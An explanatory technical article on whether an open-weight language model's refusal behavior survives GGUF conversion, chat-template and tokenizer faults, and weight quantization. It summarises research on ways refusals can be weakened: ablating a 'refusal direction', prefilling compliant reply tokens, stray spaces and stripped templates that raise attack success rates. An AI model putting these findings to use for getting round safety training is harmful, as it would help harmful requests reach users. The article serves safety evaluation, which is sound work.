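# Whether a language model's safety behavior survives conversion, quantization, merging and redeployment

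## From the model that was tested to the model that runs

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team all release such models. Before a release, the developer usually tests the model for both ability and safety. In the safety tests, testers send it requests for harmful help and count how many it declines. They test one version of the model, but users and hosting companies often run a different one. Someone has changed the file format, stored the parameters at lower precision, perhaps blended in a second model, and loaded the result with different software.

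The developer's version of a model is the *original*, and any file that someone makes from it to run in its place is a *converted copy*. A published refusal score describes the original, and only testing can show whether it also describes the copy. The answer could vary from test to test. A copy might do arithmetic as well as the original and still refuse plainly harmful requests, but respond differently to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. We therefore need to know which of the original's test results still hold for the copy and which tests someone has to run again.

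### What the developer publishes

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example. It has about eight billion *weights*, numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed afterwards. A *tokenizer* splits the input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer id. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its *activations*. It then produces a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

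The software then picks a token. Under *greedy decoding*, it always takes the one with the highest logit. Under *sampling*, it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The *KV cache* stores the keys and values the model computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step.

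Because of this loop, small numerical changes can matter. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) point out in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that a single flipped token near the start can lead to a completely different output.

A chat model also needs its conversations in an exact layout, with special markers where one speaker stops and the other begins. A small program called the *chat template* produces this layout. Meta's download contains the weights, the tokenizer data and the template in separate files. Each weight takes 16 bits, commonly in either float16 or bfloat16 format. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than float16 but keeps fewer digits. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model is 14.96 GiB.

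### The way to a laptop and to a server

A common way to run a model on a laptop is with llama.cpp, a free *inference engine*, or software that loads a model and generates text. The documentation of its *quantize* tool describes two commands. The first converts Meta's folder into a single GGUF file, which holds the weights, tokenizer data and chat template. The second performs *weight quantization*, which rounds the weights to a small set of values so that each needs fewer bits. With the preset Q4_K_M, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4.58 GiB, or 4.89 bits per weight. In llama.cpp's own benchmark, it runs at about 72 tokens per second, compared with 29 for the 16-bit file.

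Some people merge before they quantize. Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them, or folds a small trained add-on (an adapter) into the main weights.

The usual checks during this process measure general quality. llama.cpp's documentation names perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts reference text, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide goes through the same steps for Qwen3-8B and ends with a perplexity test on Wikipedia text. Neither document includes a step for testing refusals.

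A hosting company can start from the same 16-bit files and load them into an engine built for many simultaneous users, such as vLLM or SGLang. It may quantize the weights or the KV cache to fit more work onto each processor. The customer sends and receives text but can't see the file or the settings. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines in January 2026. Of these, 121 were programs that users host themselves, 51 were managed platforms, all proprietary, and 28 were routers or aggregators that stand between the user and other providers.

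Developers make some of the copies themselves. Qwen publishes GGUF files of its Qwen3 32B model at five quantization settings, and its guide suggests looking among community copies for other settings. Unsloth's *Qwen3 32B GGUF*, one of these community copies, uses Unsloth's own quantization scheme and loads with a single command. A web tool lets anyone make a copy without installing anything. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the typical chat model on a phone or laptop as a 4-bit copy, often from a third party, whose maker checked its capability but assumed, without checking, that its refusals still worked.

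Download counts support the view that many users get open models through intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one repackaging group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, and it and two similar groups together accounted for over 22%. In a sample of the most popular models, quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models accounted for 1.3%. These figures include image models, and downloads are only a proxy for use. Hugging Face (2026) also concludes that such intermediaries now influence what typical users can run.

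Different publishers usually produce different files from the same model, even at the same quantization setting. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of those (98.1%) no two publishers shared an identical file. The publishers had used different calibration data (sample text that helps decide which rounding errors matter), given some parts of the model different precision, or written different metadata. "Llama 3.1 8B at Q4_K_M" is therefore a family of files, and a safety test of one does not automatically cover the others.

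### How a model comes to refuse

After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, the model will answer most requests. Developers then train it to refuse some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it generates its own replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In preference optimization, it learns directly from pairs of a better and a worse reply, without a scoring step.

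*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied several of these methods to the same base models. Untreated, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 65.5% of the harmful requests in a test set called StrongREJECT. It fulfilled 34.3% after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on examples that reason about the request first, and 1.2% after preference optimization. But the share of harmless requests it declined because they sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to between 34.4% and 59.6%, depending on the method. A copy therefore has to preserve the boundary between what the model fulfills and what it declines, and it can err by fulfilling harmful requests or by declining harmless ones.

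Two findings about how this boundary works inside the model explain much of the worry about copies.

**Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.** Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their pretrained base versions. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and computed, at each position $k$ of the answer, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the two models:

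$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models open a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening sharply reduced harmful replies even in the base model, which had no safety training. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

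Qi and colleagues attribute this to training. Human writers do not normally write example replies that begin to help and then refuse, and RLHF can hardly penalise a harmful continuation if the model always opens with a refusal.

Later work accepts the finding but narrows its scope. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats it as something defences can use as well as a weakness. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a reason for it: once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens. The paper also finds the weakness beyond the opening of a reply, since harmful text further in can make the rest harmful too. The pattern is not inevitable. In the models that *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes, which are trained to assess a request before answering it, the effect of training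 spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

**Refusal is closely tied to one direction in the activations.** The activations at a given layer are a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Let $r$ be this difference scaled to length one. Replacing an activation $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$ removes the direction, and the models then largely stop refusing harmful requests. Adding a multiple of $r$ makes the models refuse harmless requests.

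Later work has found that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found several independent directions that each control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal, and can still represent the harmfulness when a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), derived directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information, and many of them differed substantially. Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together. A single direction is therefore still useful for controlling refusal, although it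 isn't the whole mechanism.

Both findings suggest that refusal could be fragile. Quantization slightly alters nearly every weight, and therefore the activations and logits. If the decision to refuse rests on a few tokens, a small error might change it. Kaya gives this as a reason to suspect that refusal is sensitive to any disturbance of that size, but neither finding predicts how many replies will change or in which direction.

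### Counting refusals in the original and the copy

Suppose a tester sends the same ten prompts to an original and its copy. Five are harmful and five are harmless.

| Prompt | Type | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| 3 | harmful | refuses | fulfils |
| 4 | harmful | fulfils | refuses |
| 5 | harmful | refuses | writes gibberish |
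| 6 | harmless | answers | answers |
| 7 | harmless | answers | answers |
| 8 | harmless | answers | refuses |
| 9 | harmless | refuses | refuses |
| 10 | harmless | answers | answers |

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, which is 80% for the original and 60% for the copy. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils, which is 20% for both. (Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests with a deliberate attack and otherwise call the figure the harmfulness rate.) The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can neither decline nor fulfil the request. The copy's reply to prompt 5 is an example, so it lowers the refusal rate without raising the attack success rate. *Over-refusal* is declining harmless requests, which the original does 20% of the time and the copy 40%.

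A *shift* is the copy's rate minus the original's, in percentage points. The refusal rate shifts by −20 points, the attack success rate by 0 and over-refusal by +20. *Churn* is the share of prompts whose label differs between the original and the copy, whichever way it changed. On the harmful prompts it is 60%, since the labels of prompts 3, 4 and 5 changed. The changes on prompts 3 and 4 cancel out in the attack success rate, so a copy can behave differently on many prompts and still have the same score.

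Real tests use hundreds or thousands of prompts, so software has to label the replies. The simplest method searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". It misses refusals in unusual wording and wrongly counts replies that apologise and then help as refusals. Other tests use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. Some researchers use both methods. Nguyen and colleagues used a judge for replies to harmful requests and phrase matching for over-refusal, so they measured their two rates in different ways.

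Judges also make mistakes, and not always at random. Kaya labelled several hundred pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version had written which, and compared the labels with a judge's. The two agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for three small models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that the test had cut off at 128 tokens, just as they were beginning to comply. Kaya was the only human annotator, so some of the disagreement may come from Kaya's own mistakes, but an undercount that large could hide a real difference between two versions.

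Labels also change when the model is almost the same. Kaya started each reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, a setting where many replies are close to the line between helping and refusing. Rerunning the 16-bit originals of two of the models under greedy decoding gave identical text every time. The 8-bit copies predicted reference text about as well as the originals, but their replies matched the originals' token for token in only 8%, 35% and 7% of cases. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but attack success rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Labels may well change less often on ordinary requests, where fewer replies are close calls. Even so, if a copy complies with a few prompts that its original refused, that is weak evidence that the copy has become less safe.

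## Errors in format conversion: tokenizers, chat templates and metadata

Converting a model to a 16-bit GGUF file leaves its weights almost unchanged. But the weights process only token ids, so if the converted copy turns the same conversation into different ids, the weights receive a different input and the copy may reply differently.

### Weights, formulas and settings

llama.cpp's conversion script starts from the folder that a developer publishes on Hugging Face. A reply in the forum thread *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!* lists the steps. The script reads the model's configuration and tokenizer, and picks the converter code for that architecture. It then gives each tensor (a named array of weights) the name that llama.cpp uses, and writes everything into the GGUF file.

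Faults in the weights tend to be obvious. The conversion script stops with an error if it doesn't support the architecture, and a tensor of the wrong shape usually makes conversion or loading fail. Errors from changing the number format are harder to notice. Float16 can't hold values above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero, so a bfloat16 model can lose information when converted to float16. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, described a GGUF workflow that had to run on the CPU instead of the GPU, and tentatively attributed this to float16 precision.

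A GGUF file names the model's architecture, but the engine supplies the formulas. Whoever adds an architecture to an engine therefore has to reproduce them exactly. Google's Gemma models use an activation function called GELU, a fixed curve that the model applies to its intermediate numbers. GELU has an exact version and an approximate one:

$$\text{exact: } x\,\Phi(x) \qquad\qquad \text{approximate: } \frac{x}{2}\left(1+\tanh\!\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\big(x+0.044715\,x^3\big)\right]\right)$$

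Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The exact and approximate versions never differ by more than about 0.0005. Gemma's weights need the approximate version, but some implementations used the exact one until Unsloth, Han's project, corrected the mistake. Han does not quantify the damage. An error this small would probably have an effect like that of the rounding in Kaya's 8-bit copies, which changed individual replies but did not clearly change the overall rate.

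Wrong settings can be just as hard to spot. Some models use a sliding window, which lets each token use only a fixed number of recent tokens. Han reports that Phi-3's window had to be changed from 2,047 to 2,048 tokens. An error in this setting has no effect until a conversation exceeds the window, so a short test would miss it.

### Tokenizer rules

Many current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A *pre-tokenizer* first cuts the text into chunks such as words, numbers and runs of spaces. Within each chunk, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pairs, following a list of merges learned from text. One pre-tokenizer might keep three digits together where another separates every digit, so two tokenizers with the same vocabulary and merges can produce different token ids for the same text.

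A GGUF file stores the tokenizer's vocabulary and merges, but its pre-tokenizer field holds only a name, which llama.cpp matches to its own code. Older files lack this field. In 2024, llama.cpp's maintainers found that BPE files made before their fix fall back to a default rule that is wrong "in almost all cases" (Patodiya, 2026, *Broken on Arrival*). These files still load and produce text, but they stay faulty until someone converts the model again. In August 2026, Patodiya examined 305 files for code-capable models in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found that 26 still lacked the field.

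The extent of the harm is unclear. Twelve of the 26 files are versions of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, and all twelve did badly. Even the 16-bit version solved only 16 of 164 programming tasks, about 10%, whereas the model's developers reported 65.2% with their own prompt and an easier set of checks. The default rule changed 6 to 8% of the prompt tokens, mostly in indentation and spacing. More than half of the answers weren't valid code, and about half of those failed on indentation. Patodiya leaves the cause open. The errors look like a tokenizer fault, but the other 14 files work despite lacking the same field.

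The converter now computes a fingerprint of the tokenizer's behavior, looks it up in a list of known pre-tokenizers, and stops with an error if it finds no match. The forum thread began when a user hit this error with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B. The user got past it by manually adding the new fingerprint to the list as a Qwen2 pre-tokenizer, and llama.cpp's developers later fixed the problem in their own code. Another participant had advised against editing the list without first checking that the two tokenizers behave identically. If they don't, the model converts without an error, but the software running it splits text in the wrong places.

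Tokenization mismatches still occur. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) ran six small chat models from 8-bit GGUF files and compared llama.cpp's tokenization with that of the official tokenizers. The two agreed for four of the models. For the other two, TinyLlama and Phi, the study bypassed llama.cpp's tokenizer and gave the model the official token ids directly.

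### Special tokens

The converter also has to record the ids of special tokens, such as those that mark where the input starts or where a turn ends.

A common fault is a duplicated start-of-sequence token, which occurs when the chat template inserts one and the tokenizer adds another. Han found this in Llama 3 fine-tunes, where the training examples began with two start tokens but later prompts began with one, and said that it also affected Mistral and Gemma. He reported lower accuracy but gave no numbers. llama.cpp prints a warning about duplicates and tries to remove them, but the removal could fail. A 2025 code change, *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos*, fixed a case in which the program's settings differed from the template's and both tokens stayed in the prompt.

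The engine stops generating when the model produces the end-of-turn token. If the file records the wrong token, the model may run on past the end of its reply, or the marker may appear as visible text. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison describes stray end-of-turn markers after Phi-4's replies and traces them to a bug in the tokenizer definition that Microsoft had released. Daniel and Michael Han found this bug and a small one in the chat template, and published corrected GGUF files. These files were better than an exact conversion, which would have preserved both bugs. Anyone comparing such a copy with its original needs to know which tokenizer and template the developer used in its safety tests.

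### Chat templates

Every model family has its own template for formatting conversations. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists five different chat models' templates, all of them distinct. Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 each use their own markers around a message, Mistral puts the user's message between a pair of instruction tags, and DeepSeek 7B uses plain-text labels.

The table shows what a model might receive when a user asks a single question. The faulty version repeats the start token and omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

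| Position | Correct rendering | Faulty rendering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-sequence token | start-of-sequence token |
| 2 | marker that opens the user's turn | second start-of-sequence token |
| 3 | "What is the capital of Peru?" | marker that opens the user's turn |
| 4 | marker that closes the turn | "What is the capital of Peru?" |
| 5 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | marker that closes the turn |

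In both cases the model continues from the last row. After the correct rendering, the next token is the start of an answer, but the faulty rendering doesn't indicate that it is the assistant's turn.

The missing marker caused most of the problems when an engineer first ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM engine. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the debugging. The test, an early version of the Kimi Vendor Verifier, sends about 4,000 requests and counts valid tool calls (structured instructions for another program to carry out). Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls. The first run on vLLM produced only 218, although 3,705 of its requests ended normally, without an error message.

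The engineer rendered the prompts outside vLLM and sent it the finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to lie in how vLLM applied the template. There turned out to be three faults:

- **A dropped option.** Kimi's template adds the assistant marker only if the engine asks for it. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only those options that the tokenizer's code declares by name, and this one was not declared. vLLM silently dropped it.
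- **An empty message.** When an earlier message contained no text, vLLM replaced the empty string with a list holding one empty item. The template could handle only strings, so it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** vLLM discarded valid tool calls if their ids departed from Kimi's official format. The model sometimes wrote such ids after seeing irregular ones earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old ids before the model sees them.

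After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed validation, some because the model called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls while the model is generating, and vLLM had no equivalent.

A file can also lack a template. Patodiya tested two community copies of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that had none, so Ollama used a generic layout. In a short test, 28 of their 30 answers continued into invented chat turns. With the right template, the two files solved 98 and 101 of 164 tasks, up from 16 and 18.

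In 2026, an Ollama user found that even a correct GGUF file is no guarantee. The user's forum post, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, concerns a community copy of Gemma 4 26B. The file contained the full template, but Hugging Face's download service for Ollama supplied a separate one of 159 bytes, and Ollama used that. The short template covers an optional system message, a user message and the start of the reply. It has no provision for tools, images or the model's reasoning mode. The user saw the same problem in files from several large publishers, but apparently not in Ollama's own version of the model, for which Ollama has dedicated code. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the rest was lost in translation, since Hugging Face and Ollama use different template languages. Inspecting the GGUF file would not have revealed the problem. (Someone can also alter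 a template on purpose, which is a question of file security.)

Developers can guard against chat template mismatches during training. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a production template that differs from the training template by even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model. Laguna's developers therefore re-rendered the conversation with the production template after every generation step and checked that the text matched exactly.

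### How often conversion errors are silent

The largest study of converters, *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023), covers ONNX, a common format for moving neural networks between software frameworks. It analysed 200 resolved failure reports from two ONNX converters. The converter crashed in 112 of them and produced a model that computed incorrect results in 65 (33%).

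These are shares of reported failures, and most conversions succeed. When the researchers converted real models from Hugging Face, only 20 of 1,605 (about 1%) gave different outputs, even counting differences as small as $10^{-7}$. The share was 9% for artificial networks designed to cover unusual cases. But the researchers gave the original and converted models the same numerical inputs, so the test could not detect tokenizer or template faults.

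Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied 929 bugs in five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, from reports up to December 2024. Of the 132 bugs that occurred during model conversion, 108 caused a crash and 2 a hang. The other 22 produced faulty files, 8 of which looked complete and came without a warning. In one case, llama.cpp converted a broken input file without warning. The researchers traced 12 of the 929 bugs to incorrect tokenization. These counts probably understate silent errors, because the data include only bugs that someone noticed and reported.

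Conversion errors can take a long time to notice. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 90 silent errors in the inference engines vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with otherwise normal-looking text. About a quarter of the errors came from the engine's version of the model, including wrong parameters and chat templates. One of the 90 errors, in vLLM, cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a common-sense test by nearly 30%. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM was misusing the model's sliding window.

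### What template errors do to refusals

All of the faults above were noticed because of poor performance, such as failed programming tasks, lost tool calls or lower benchmark scores. None of the reports includes refusal counts. There is still good reason to expect an effect on refusals, because safety training presents harmful requests in one exact layout, with the refusal starting right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A faulty template changes the text immediately before the response's first tokens, which Qi and colleagues found to strongly affect whether a model refuses.

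During an unrelated experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) noticed that a space added by mistake after the chat template made a model answer harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, they report that the space weakened refusals in six of eight open models, but not in Llama 2 or Llama 3. They suggest that because a separate space token usually comes before a number in pretraining text, the space pushes the model to begin a numbered list instead of a refusal. They counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, and a manual check agreed with that label in 74 of 80 cases.

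*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. The paper is mainly about training small models on larger models' outputs, but the researchers also removed parts of the template from three unmodified chat models. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

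| Model | Full template | No start or end-of-turn tokens | No role markers | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

The rate rose in all nine comparisons, by between 3 and 31 points. For Gemma and Qwen, removing only the role markers raised it more than removing the whole template, so a partly correct template can be more dangerous than none. On a second test set, SORRY-Bench, replacing the template with plain text raised the rate by 4 to 9 points. These results are the best evidence that template faults can weaken refusals in fairly recent models, but all three models are small and the researchers removed whole components on purpose. A duplicated start token or a missing newline is a smaller change and may have a smaller effect.

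*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of 75 biology prompts with chat formatting and none without it. This one-person project from a weekend hackathon deserves little weight. The markers it describes as standard for Gemma 4 differ from those in the template that the Ollama user found. Since 23 of the 75 prompts were harmless, at least 13 of the 65 lost refusals were mistaken refusals of harmless prompts.

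Tokenizer faults could also affect safety behavior. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) show in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that splitting the same text into different tokens can change whether a model refuses. But they found the most damaging splits through a deliberate search, and a wrong pre-tokenizer would produce them only by chance.

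## How weight quantization changes the weights

Quantization changes nearly all of the weights, unlike conversion to 16-bit GGUF. How much each weight changes depends partly on the other weights in its block.

### Rounding one block

Quantization software divides each tensor into small blocks. Every block gets its own *scale*, which is the distance between neighbouring values that the block can hold. Four bits can encode 16 whole numbers, or *codes*. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, sets the scale from the largest weight in the block, divides every weight by it and rounds the result:

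$$s=\frac{\max_i |w_i|}{7},\qquad q_i=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right),\qquad \hat w_i = s\,q_i$$

The file holds only the scale $s$ and the codes $q_i$. When the engine runs the model, it multiplies each code by the scale to get the approximate weight $\hat w_i$. Dividing by 7 gives codes from −7 to 7. Some implementations divide by 8, and others add an offset to each block so the codes can cover a range that isn't centred on zero.

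For example, a block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.70. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10. Adding a fifth weight of 2.10 raises the scale to 0.30.

| Weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Decoded | Code at scale 0.30 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.30 | −3 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 2.10 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 2.10 |

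Without the outlier, no weight moves by more than 0.03. With it, the two smallest weights disappear and 0.70 becomes 0.60.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the usual approximation that the error is spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, where $s$ is the scale. Its variance is then $s^2/12$, and each extra bit roughly halves the scale and quarters the variance. Smaller blocks also reduce the error, because an outlier then increases the scale for fewer weights. But every block needs its own scale, and a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" files use more than four bits per weight.

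### GPTQ and AWQ

A layer multiplies its weights $W$ by its inputs $X$, and later layers receive only the product. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore look for rounded weights $\widehat W$ that minimize the squared error in the layer's output:

$$\lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert_2^2$$

The method works through one layer at a time:

1. It runs calibration data through the model, records the inputs $X$ that reach the layer, and computes $H=2XX^\top$, which measures how strongly the inputs vary together.
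2. It rounds one column of the weight matrix to the nearest available values.
3. It adjusts all the columns it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible.
4. It moves to the next column, and repeats until it has rounded them all.

When GPTQ rounds a weight $w_q$, the adjustment to the remaining weights in its row is

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-\operatorname{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

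Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.13, multiply two inputs that are nearly always equal, and the scale is 0.10. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.10, so their sum falls from 0.27 to 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.10 and adds the lost 0.04 to the second, making it 0.17, which rounds to 0.20. The sum is now 0.30, which is off by 0.03 instead of 0.07. GPTQ moves the second weight further from its original value than round-to-nearest does, but it keeps the layer's output closer to the original.

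An older method chose each weight to round by searching for the one that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well on large layers. A fixed order lets all rows share most of the computation, and GPTQ can quantize a model with 175 billion parameters in about four GPU-hours. Recent successors refine the compensation step but are still designed to match the output of the full-precision model. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) corrects for an error that the compensation itself introduces, and *G²PTQ* (2026) adds gradient information.

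AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) keeps the same rounding rule but changes the weights before rounding them. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. When they kept 1% of the input channels (columns of the weight matrix) at 16 bits, perplexity fell to 11.39 if they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 if they chose those with the largest weights.

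Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit columns is slow on real hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them. It multiplies a channel's weights by a factor $s>1$ and divides the matching inputs by $s$, which leaves their product unchanged before rounding. The rounding error on that channel becomes about $s$ times smaller on average, because dividing the input by $s$ also divides the error's effect by $s$. In the four-weight block above, 0.07 decodes to 0.10, an error of 0.03. With $s=2$, the weight becomes 0.14, which still rounds to 0.10. Halving that gives 0.05, so the error drops to 0.02.

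The factor can't grow without limit. Scaling the important 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B by 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92, but scaling them by 4 gave 12.36, because the enlarged weights had raised the scale of 21% of the groups and so coarsened the rounding of their neighbours. AWQ therefore searches for the channel factors that minimize

$$\lVert Q(W\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf s))\operatorname{diag}(\mathbf s)^{-1}X-WX\rVert$$

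where $Q$ is the rounding step. To keep the search small, it sets each factor to the channel's average activation size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and tries a range of powers. The paper argues that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text, because it fits the weights to that text in detail, whereas AWQ takes only an average per channel.

### k-quants and the importance matrix

llama.cpp's k-quants store scales economically by nesting them. In the 4-bit type, Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight groups of 32. Each group has a scale $s_g$ and a minimum $m_g$, both 6-bit integers, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers, $d$ and $d_{\min}$, that convert them into real values:

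$$\hat w = d\,s_g\,q-d_{\min}\,m_g,\qquad q\in\{0,\dots,15\}$$

The layout in Modular's *block_Q4_K* uses 144 bytes per super-block, or 4.5 bits per weight. Giving each group its own 16-bit scale and minimum would take 5 bits per weight. llama.cpp tries several candidate scales and keeps the one with the smallest reconstruction error for the block, rather than setting the scale from the largest weight alone.

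A preset such as Q4_K_M mixes tensor types. It stores most tensors as Q4_K and gives more bits to some that are sensitive to rounding, so Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight. With the smaller preset Q4_K_S, the average is 4.67, and the *pure* option turns the mixing off, according to llama.cpp's documentation.

An *importance matrix* changes the scale search. llama.cpp runs calibration text through the model and records the mean squared input of each channel, $E[x_i^2]$. It then weights the rounding errors accordingly, so the search minimizes approximately

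$$\sum_i E[x_i^2]\,(w_i-\hat w_i)^2$$

vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* describes the same idea for files that run on vLLM. The sum is what remains of GPTQ's objective if one ignores how different inputs vary together. Without those cross terms, the method can't use one weight to cancel another's error, but it can decide which weights deserve accuracy.

Suppose that the outlier in the five-weight block has such small inputs that its importance is a hundredth of the other weights'. At scale 0.30, the weighted error is 0.0293, all of it from the small weights. A scale of 0.10 reduces the outlier to 0.70, but the weighted error is only 0.0209, so the search selects that scale. Without the weighting, the error would be much larger at 0.10 than at 0.30.

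### 4-bit floating-point formats

Recent GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. These numbers can take only unevenly spaced values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. In the MXFP4 format, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, so each weight takes 4.25 bits in total. *CertiSum* (2026) explains that the software picks the scale from the block's largest magnitude, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to the nearest available value. With a scale of 0.125, the block 0.12, −0.30, 0.07, 0.70 becomes 0.125, −0.25, 0.0625, 0.75. Small weights are more accurate than they would be with evenly spaced values, and large weights are less accurate.

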